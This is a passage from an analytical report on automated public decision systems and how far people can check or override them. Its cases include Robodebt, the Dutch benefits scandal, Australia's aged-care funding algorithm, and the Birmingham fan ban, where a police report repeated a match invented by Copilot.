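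The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated events from 2015, 2017 and 2018, and found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Canberra Daily reports that the commission did not refer the finding to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made to it were not admissible in criminal proceedings. An inquiry may therefore obtain evidence about who knew what that prosecutors cannot use.

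The scheme ended only after the government conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019.

### How the Dutch scandal differed

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The system did not show staff why an application had scored highly, so they had no explanation to examine or reject.

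The model helped select families, but much of the harm came from a strict reading of the law. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. In a 2017 memo, a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group that year. Most of those parents received no compensation until after 2019.

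Dutch parents usually lost their appeals, whereas Australian claimants could win at a tribunal, although a win did not help other claimants. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019, and lower courts mostly followed it. Courts hearing appeals about repayment also did not examine why the model had selected the family. A parliamentary committee condemned the whole episode in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The number of families harmed because of the model is still uncertain, because many came under suspicion through investigations of their childminding agencies.

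### Australia's home-care algorithm

The Royal Commission considered Robodebt's removal of "the human element" through automation a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes that conclusion in its examination of another system, which penalises jobseekers. Australia's new home care system keeps a person in the process but no longer lets that person change the result.

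Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. It places each eligible person in one of eight main funding levels, initially worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor meets the person and records answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* lists the main subjects, including the person's health and ability to function, existing support and the reason for the assessment.

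One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. Neither needs machine learning. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that the department also says it is not AI.

Assessors cannot override either result, apart from narrow exceptions mentioned in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Otherwise, the system is designed so that they must rely completely on the output, even when they are certain that the level is too low. The model of blame in the theory section does not apply here, because an assessor's doubts cannot change the result.

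### How the override disappeared

*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove the override came before the 2024–25 budget. Yet HelloCare reports that guidance in May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. The guidance may have described the arrangements that applied until November, but an assessor reading it was unlikely to expect the change.

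The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of records released under freedom-of-information law, includes an internal email headed "Dot points on override". The email is dated 14 October 2025, 18 days before the programme began. The department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) explains that when the new version of the tool started, assessors had to restart assessments already in progress, including some that only needed a final decision.

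The legal basis for the bar was hard to find. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, traced it to page 37 of an assessors' guide, which cited rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules. That rule does not mention overriding. Paul Scarr sat on the Senate committee that scrutinised the rules and said that nothing put before the committee had suggested such a bar.

The Ombudsman later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. This is consistent with Scarr, because officials generally need a legal power to make a decision. If the rules give that power only to the algorithm, assessors cannot lawfully override it, even if no rule forbids overrides. Rewriting the guide would therefore not be enough to restore overrides.

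### Consistency against accuracy

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Assessors work for many organisations, which won five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in 2024. If each assessor could choose the level of funding, the amount an older person received might depend on who assessed them. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, also rejected the claim that the algorithm replaces assessors, arguing that it relies on them documenting their advice in the tool first (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026).

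Consistency is valuable, but it can also mean repeating the same mistake. Suppose a woman needs level 6, and three assessors using their own judgement would choose levels 5, 6 and 7, an average error of two thirds of a level. An algorithm that always gives her level 6 is more accurate than the assessors are on average, but one that always gives level 5 is less accurate, and everyone in her situation gets too little. Without an override, the case for the algorithm depends on whether its errors are smaller than the disagreements it removes.

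There is little evidence on that point. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the funding algorithm. But the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials have also acknowledged that they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm and that nobody had audited it.

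The tool combines 11 established questionnaires, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that their error rates compound. If each gave a wrong result for 3 per cent of people, independently of the others, about 28 per cent of people would have at least one wrong result. But many of those errors would not change anyone's level, because they would be too small or would cancel each other out. An assessor who combined the same questionnaires by judgement would face the same errors. The article's more serious objection is that no study has tested how well the integrated assessments predict the services people later need.

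The department could test part of this with its own records. If assessors adjusted results before November 2025 and the software saved both versions, researchers could count how often the two differed and in which direction. Independent clinicians could then review a sample of those cases without knowing which level came from the algorithm.

### Changing the answers

Assessors can still influence the result through the answers they enter. If a man can dress himself on good days but not on bad ones, an assessor who expects the algorithm to give him too little support may answer based on the bad days. Polish job-centre counsellors chose answers to produce a particular profile, even though they were allowed to override the profile the system assigned. Australian assessors have a stronger reason to choose answers this way because they have no other way to change the level of support.

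No published data seem to show how often assessors stretch their answers. If the practice is common, the tool is less consistent than it looks, because two people with the same needs may get different levels depending on how far each assessor is willing to go. Clients of honest assessors would then be at a disadvantage.

On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the funding algorithm that may help show whether assessors adjust their answers. If it reveals where one funding level ends and the next begins, assessors can now see which answers would move a person to a different level. Researchers could compare scores from before and after that date. A new cluster just above the boundaries would suggest that assessors were adjusting answers, although some might only be documenting needs more carefully. The disclosure also makes it easier for families to spot mistakes, so a cluster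 would not be a good reason to make the algorithm secret again.

### What the complaints can show

Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) refers to people with motor neurone disease who did not receive even minimal support. Such cases can reveal a pattern worth investigating, for example an algorithm that gives too little weight to how fast a condition progresses, but not how often it happens. Few people complain about getting too much support, though a letter to the minister from independent and minor-party members of parliament, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), raised assessments that were too high as well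 as too low.

Requests for formal review rose nearly sixfold, according to the Aged Care Guide, an Australian consumer website. It gives these outcomes.

| Outcome of the review request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| Total | 541 | 100% |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on, but only 24 per cent of requests led to a change. It is hard to choose between these figures because some people who withdrew their requests may have given up, while others may have obtained a new assessment in the meantime. A changed decision does not prove that the algorithm was at fault, since the assessor may have entered a wrong answer. The increase in requests could reflect worse decisions, more publicity or the start of a new programme.

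The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and the contributions people must pay among the features that the Inspector-General believes are speeding up older people's decline. If an older woman goes into a nursing home after six months, her case alone would not show whether she was given too low a level of support or the right level too late.

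### The Ombudsman's finding and the Senate's bill

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes two main grounds: assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The October disclosure was welcome, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

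The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Commission had identified the risk in its July 2023 report, more than two years before Support at Home began.

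The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so its finding is strong evidence about how the department ran the system but almost none about the error rate. A system that is usually right may still be unreasonable if people cannot understand or correct it.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the delegate, the official who formally makes the decision, substitute a different decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

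The Senate had already passed a broader bill on 2 July 2026, with support from the opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock. The bill would let assessors overturn a result that they believe understates someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could ask for reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The governing Labor party opposed the bill but promised its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee that oversight, and SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the promise did not calm the critics.

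If assessors can only raise a level, the bill creates a bias of its own. Suppose A$30 million pays for 1,000 people at an average of A$30,000 each. If assessors raise one person in ten by A$10,000, the average becomes A$31,000 and the same money covers about 968 people, so 32 must wait. Some of those increases will correct real mistakes, but assessors don't see the people who have to wait as a result. This supports the department's concern about fairness, though it is a better argument for monitoring overrides, or allowing them in both directions, than for leaving known mistakes in place.

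A Senate committee that was due to report by 24 November similarly recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law, and comments that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

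The bar has outlasted all these criticisms so far.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the 2024–25 budget | Government decides to remove the override |
| 1 November 2025 | Support at Home begins without it |
| 2 July 2026 | Senate passes the override bill |
| 6 October 2026 | Department publishes information on the funding algorithm |
| 26 October 2026 | Ombudsman reports unreasonable administration |
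| Late November 2026 | Senate committee recommends an override |
| January 2027 | Expected start of a review route for exceptional circumstances |
| First half of 2027 | Report due from an independent review of both algorithms |

The effect of the January route will depend on who can use it. If assessors can refer any result they think is wrong, it could work much like an override with a second opinion, but if an older person must first prove that the circumstances are exceptional, it will not correct ordinary mistakes, which may be far more common.

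### Disability budgets and the tribunal

A similar dispute has begun over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities. Under a planned method, an assessor will write a report on a person's needs, and an official will approve a total budget calculated from it. According to *a new way of planning*, from the agency that runs the scheme (NDIA), the law requires the budget to follow a method set out in the rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that people with similar needs should then receive similar budgets, and that it will be clearer how officials decide the amounts.

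The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's January 2026 fact sheet, *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning*, says the review pathway will stay the same. Participants can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt cases. However, according to press reports, the tribunal could send a participant back for a new assessment but not set the budget itself.

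Both accounts could be true, because people could keep the same right to go to a tribunal while the tribunal could change less. A tribunal that reviews a decision usually has the same powers as the official who made it. If the official must apply a fixed method to the report, the tribunal may have to do the same. Suppose a report records 10 hours of help a week when a man needs 14. The tribunal could have the report corrected, and his budget would rise. But if the report is right and the method allows too little for help at night, the tribunal might have no power to add the money.

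The fact sheet gave mid-2026 as the starting date, but it is unclear whether officials have yet set any budgets this way. In March 2026, the Australian autism organisation Amaze (2026) complained that the government had released very little information about the calculation and had not published drafts of all the rules. It also objected that nobody had tested the assessment tool's validity with autistic people.

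Participants are due to receive the assessor's report with their plan, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*. The report is more useful than a budget figure alone because participants can check whether the assessor understood their needs. However, they will not be able to check whether the budget follows from the report unless the government also publishes the method in full.

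## AI outputs passed from one institution to another

An AI output can reach officials who never used the system that produced it, as Mrs Hallam's flag reached the housing department. These officials have to decide how far to trust both the output and the institution that passed it on. In Birmingham in 2025, a police report included a football match that an AI assistant had invented, and the committee that received it did not notice. Several bodies have investigated the case in detail, so readers can trace the false claim from one document to the next.

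### The Birmingham ban, day by day

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council convened its Safety Advisory Group, in which the police, the fire service, the football club and others advise on safety at sports grounds. The council can enforce that advice through the ground's safety certificate. The Home Secretary told Parliament that the council made the decision on the advice of the group, which acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police (Hansard, 2026).

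The police originally planned to admit Maccabi's supporters. On 1 October an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. In a review, the national football policing unit described the information from this call as the "tipping point". Nobody recorded the call, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

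| Date in 2025 | What happened | Known AI material |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally and say they would prefer no away fans | None |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale | |
| 10 October | A police commander replies in a letter with several inaccuracies | Some, according to MPs |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that Maccabi's fans get no tickets | None |
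| 20 October | Maccabi announces that it will not take any tickets | |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a new written report from the police, and keeps its advice | The invented match, and perhaps more |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans | |

### How much the invented match explains

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, details eight inaccuracies in the report for the 24 October meeting. One was the claim that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023. There was no such match, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. Someone from the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

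The invented match did not cause the ban, because the group had given its advice eight days before reading about the match, after two oral briefings that did not cover it. The sentence about West Ham described no disorder, so it added little to the case against the fans. By the time the group read it, Maccabi had turned down the tickets.

Most of the other inaccuracies exaggerated what happened in Amsterdam or the part Maccabi's fans played in it. The report claimed that fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. The number was about 2,000 in the force's own records, and the Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers in the call,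 but for an Israeli national team match in Paris. The chief constable told MPs that the 5,000 figure was a professional assumption about the whole operation. On either account, the report presented an estimate or a half-remembered remark as fact, and AI was not involved.

AI may have strengthened the police's view before the ban, although no published evidence shows that they would have recommended anything different without it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, finds that the letter of 10 October already included material about Amsterdam from an AI search, though it does not identify which claims came from the search. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies to the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

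The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, has said that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. Given the dates, the briefing can only have underpinned the group's decision to keep the ban.

Cooke mainly blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This resembles selective adherence, but nobody knows whether officers would have checked a Copilot answer that favoured Maccabi's fans. The police also had sound reasons for concern, including intelligence received in early September that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. Middle East Eye reports that local MP Ayoub Khan and a Jewish group critical of Israel faulted Cooke's inquiry for not hearing enough from Muslims.

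### What the group asked for and what it could check

On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". Before the 24 October meeting, the chair asked for written information robust enough to support a fresh decision. The police answered each request with a more detailed document, and the second document had more errors than the first. This fits the earlier research on how people defend a position they have already taken. The Home Affairs Committee likewise concluded that the requests let the police "further harden their evidence".

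If the chair had asked for the source of each claim instead of a fuller rationale, the police would have had to look for a record of the West Ham match and would not have found one.

Richard Brooks, a director at the council, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the group was not competent to reinterpret police evidence, just as its members could not investigate fire safety advice. He added that it was already unusual for the group to ask its partners to set out their evidence in writing. Deferring to the police is reasonable for secret intelligence, which the group cannot test, but harder to defend for public facts. Anyone could have looked up the fixture, and Dutch official reports on the Amsterdam disorder were available. Several representatives of Aston Villa also attended the meetings. The group could have caught the error but had no particular reason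 to suspect it.

Police forces can signal how reliable information is without revealing its source. Intelligence staff assess the information, remove sensitive details and attach a code for how others may handle it. Some material in the report had not gone through this process, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the group could not tell which statements specialists had assessed and which came from a quick search.

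Formally, the group could have rejected the recommendation, but Cooke found that the police had made their case so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept it. An unusually large number of senior officers also attended. The Home Affairs Committee puts more of the blame on the group. In the committee's view, the group agreed to the ban on such thin evidence that it later had to ask the police for more.

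Each body could also say that another was responsible. The elected commissioner who oversees the force told MPs that the ban was not a police decision. The council replied that the group only gives advice and relies on the police for its assessment of risk. The council's leader opposed the ban, but did not think any council leader would go against such serious advice. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an automated score counts as a decision when the recipient relies strongly on it. This avoids the problem for automated scores, but no such rule covers a police recommendation.

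### How the AI use came to light

In November 2025 *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", not AI. On 6 January 2026 he told them "We do not use AI" and said an officer had found the match through Google. He wrote to correct this six days later. The Home Affairs Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford had not known about it at the hearing, although others in the force knew by then.

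According to Guildford's evidence, the officer searched online because the national football intelligence system had no entry for an earlier Maccabi match in the UK. The national lead for football policing told MPs that this meant nobody had recorded any incidents at such matches. The empty result was therefore mildly reassuring about the fans. The officer searched further and replaced it with a fixture that looked real but gave the group no information about the fans' behaviour.

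The force lost track of the claim's source before the report reached the group. Commanders who did not know the claim came from Copilot could not have told the group, even if a rule had required them to. The investigators were also fortunate that the error was easy to expose. If Copilot had only exaggerated the number of arrests in Amsterdam, they might have taken the error for another misunderstanding of what the Dutch police said.

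### What followed

Guildford announced his retirement in January. The committee's report of February 2026 criticised the force for failing to make basic checks and asked the government to consider how much challenge advisory groups should be able to provide. In its response, which the Home Affairs Committee published on 29 April, the government promised new guidance but declined for now to create a formal way to escalate contentious cases.

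On 26 August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

The force suspended Copilot for this kind of work and, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), barred AI from similar intelligence work. The article also summarises the inspectorate's final report of 4 September. The inspectorate wants chief constables to put strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI. New guidance, due by the end of the year, should tell members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have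 a person verify its output.

A declaration of AI use would have given the Birmingham group a reason to check the fixture. But staff are least likely to declare a tool they were not supposed to use, and a declaration would not have helped catch the error about the 5,000 officers. Requiring a source for every factual claim would cover both errors. It would also be easier to enforce, because a reader can see that a source is missing but cannot tell that someone used Copilot.

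### Facial recognition matches

Face-matching software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a database and returns a list of people who look similar. A specialist unit may run the search and send a name to detectives, who later send a case to prosecutors. Both the unit and the detectives can leave out the warnings that came with the match when they pass it on.

Detroit detectives received a warning with a facial recognition match, but it did not prevent a wrongful arrest. The Michigan State Police had matched an image of a shoplifter to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. They told Detroit's police in their report that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen video of the theft but had not witnessed it. The contractor picked Williams,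 and the police arrested him in January 2020. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up was not independent of the match it seemed to confirm. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who had watched the same video was likely to choose him for the same reason. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based only on a match, or on a line-up held directly after a match without other evidence.

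Prosecutors and defendants may not know that police identified a suspect through a facial recognition match. *The Washington Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 American investigations that used the technology and reported in 2024 that police routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Some police reports stated only that officers had identified the suspect "through investigative means". A defence lawyer who reads that phrase will not think to ask how many other people the software listed, or whether someone edited the image before the search.

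The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, will examine police technology in the UK and mentions concerns about bias in facial recognition. Prosecutors would learn more about the software from better bias tests, such as those that followed the Bridges ruling, but they would not learn from them that a particular case began with a facial recognition match.

### Citizenship flags for election offices

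SAVE is a US federal service that checks people's citizenship or immigration status for other agencies. It matches each person's details against government databases, a task that does not require machine learning. In 2025 the government made it free for states, connected it to Social Security records and let election offices check voters in bulk. Social Security records can be out of date because people who become citizens do not always report the change.

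Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". It sent the names to the counties, which had to investigate and could ask voters for proof of citizenship. Voters who did not reply within 30 days could lose their registration. Travis County received 97 names and found that about a quarter of these voters had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving-licence agency, so the state had evidence that some of the people whose names it sent out were citizens.

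Even a very accurate match can produce mostly wrong flags when it covers so many people. If SAVE wrongly flagged only one citizen in 10,000, a list of 18 million voters, almost all of them citizens, would produce about 1,800 false flags, or two thirds of the Texas total. The true error rate is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the Travis figure because the other voters on the county's list may or may not have been citizens.

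The election offices knew that the names came from a database and could compare them with other records. But a voter who missed the letter might learn about the flag only when they tried to vote. Cancelling a registration after 30 days without a reply also treats silence as evidence against the voter, although people often fail to reply for other reasons, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed.

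### Police statements written with AI

In England and Wales, a written witness statement can serve as evidence without the witness coming to court if nobody objects in time. The witness declares that the statement is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, but does not have to declare who or what chose the words. If an officer uses an AI tool to turn notes or a recording into a statement, the court receives it as the officer's own account.

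How often this happens is unclear. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) covers an October case in which a senior Derbyshire officer came under investigation over the use of Copilot in criminal cases. The allegation concerns decisions, not statements sent to court, so it is only indirect evidence of what courts receive.

The defence can refuse to accept a written statement, and the officer then normally has to give evidence in person. A lawyer can compare the officer's answers with the statement and any video. This right of refusal is stronger than the one the Birmingham group had in practice, but lawyers are unlikely to use it on a fluent statement that shows no sign of AI use. When a defendant pleads guilty, the court may never test the statement.

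Even a full cross-examination may not reveal what the AI added to a police report, because an officer who has read and signed a generated draft may come to remember events the way the draft describes them. Comparing the first draft with the recording would help, provided someone kept both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One, an American tool that writes police reports from body-camera audio, did not save its first draft. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft and to disclose in the report that they used AI.

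The table compares what recipients knew and could do in each case.

| Output and recipient | Knew about the tool? | Could test the output? | Could refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report, Birmingham's advisory group | No | Yes for public facts, no for secret intelligence | Formally, but with little real choice |
| Face match, detectives | Yes | Partly, by looking for independent evidence | Yes |
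| Face match, prosecutors and defendants | Often not | Only if the police disclose it | Only if they know about it |
| SAVE flag, election offices | Yes | Often, against state and county records | States usually could; counties had to follow up the names |
| AI-assisted statement, courts and defence in England and Wales | Not necessarily | By questioning the officer or checking a recording | The defence can require the officer to attend |

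### Why a restated claim seems stronger

When a trusted body repeats a claim without its source, readers judge the claim by that body's reputation, so they can reasonably decide not to check a doubtful claim. Suppose a police report repeats a claim from an AI search that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but does not name the source. In the units of the earlier model, a member of an advisory group loses 3 by relying on a wrong claim and 0.2 by checking a claim. If 2 per cent of claims in police reports are wrong, the member would expect to lose 0.06 by not checking, so a check would not seem worthwhile. If the member knew about the AI search and its error rate, the expected loss would be 0.6, and a check would be well worthwhile.

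Repetition can also look like corroboration. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two independent sources, each right 80 per cent of the time, both support it. The chance that it is true is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. If the second source only copied the first, the chance is still 80 per cent. Some inaccuracies in the police letter of 10 October reappeared in the report of 24 October, and a group member who read both might have thought that the police had confirmed them. Similarly, two results seemed to agree in the Detroit line-up, but one had largely produced the other.

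Partners should not have to recheck everything they receive. A fire officer who had to verify police intelligence, or a housing officer who had to audit tax records, would have little time for anything else. Trusted institutions save their partners work by checking claims before passing them on. The arrangement fails when they present unchecked claims in the same form as checked ones.

### Partners that rejected or suspended an output

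Some recipients have refused doubtful outputs. In January 2019 Texas used driving-licence records, not SAVE, to compile a list of about 95,000 registered voters who might not be citizens, and sent it to its counties. Many of these people had become citizens after getting their licences. County officials compared the names with their own records and found people who had already proved their citizenship, and within days the state told counties that about 25,000 names should not be on the list. Some counties had held back their letters to voters. A federal judge then stopped counties from cancelling registrations without the court's approval, and the state withdrew the list in a settlement that April.

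Unlike the Birmingham group, the Texas counties knew how the state had compiled the list and had their own records to compare it with, so they could reject wrong names without rejecting the rest. This fits the earlier prediction that partners will tell right outputs from wrong ones only if they can inspect the evidence. But voting rights groups sued within days, so outside pressure also contributed, and a less controversial list might have received less attention.

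In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept any reports written with the help of AI. They cited one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The rule protects prosecutors who cannot tell accurate AI-written reports from inaccurate ones, but it excludes both. It also depends on officers being honest about how they wrote their reports, as the Birmingham case shows.

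Police in New Jersey sent a video of a robbery to the New York Police Department, which ran a facial recognition search and returned Francisco Arteaga's name as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. In June 2023, more than three years after the robbery, a New Jersey appeal court ordered the prosecution to give him missing details of the search, including the software's error rates and the other candidates it had returned. The ruling gave the defence a way to test the match but did not exclude it.

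English judges have found it easier to reject invented legal cases. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited for the claimant did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for his research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Every citation gives the location of the judgment, so a judge can discover a missing one in minutes. The West Ham match was just as easy to look up, because it came with a date and a competition. But judges expect to read the cases that lawyers cite, whereas nobody in the Birmingham group considered it their job to check what the police told them.
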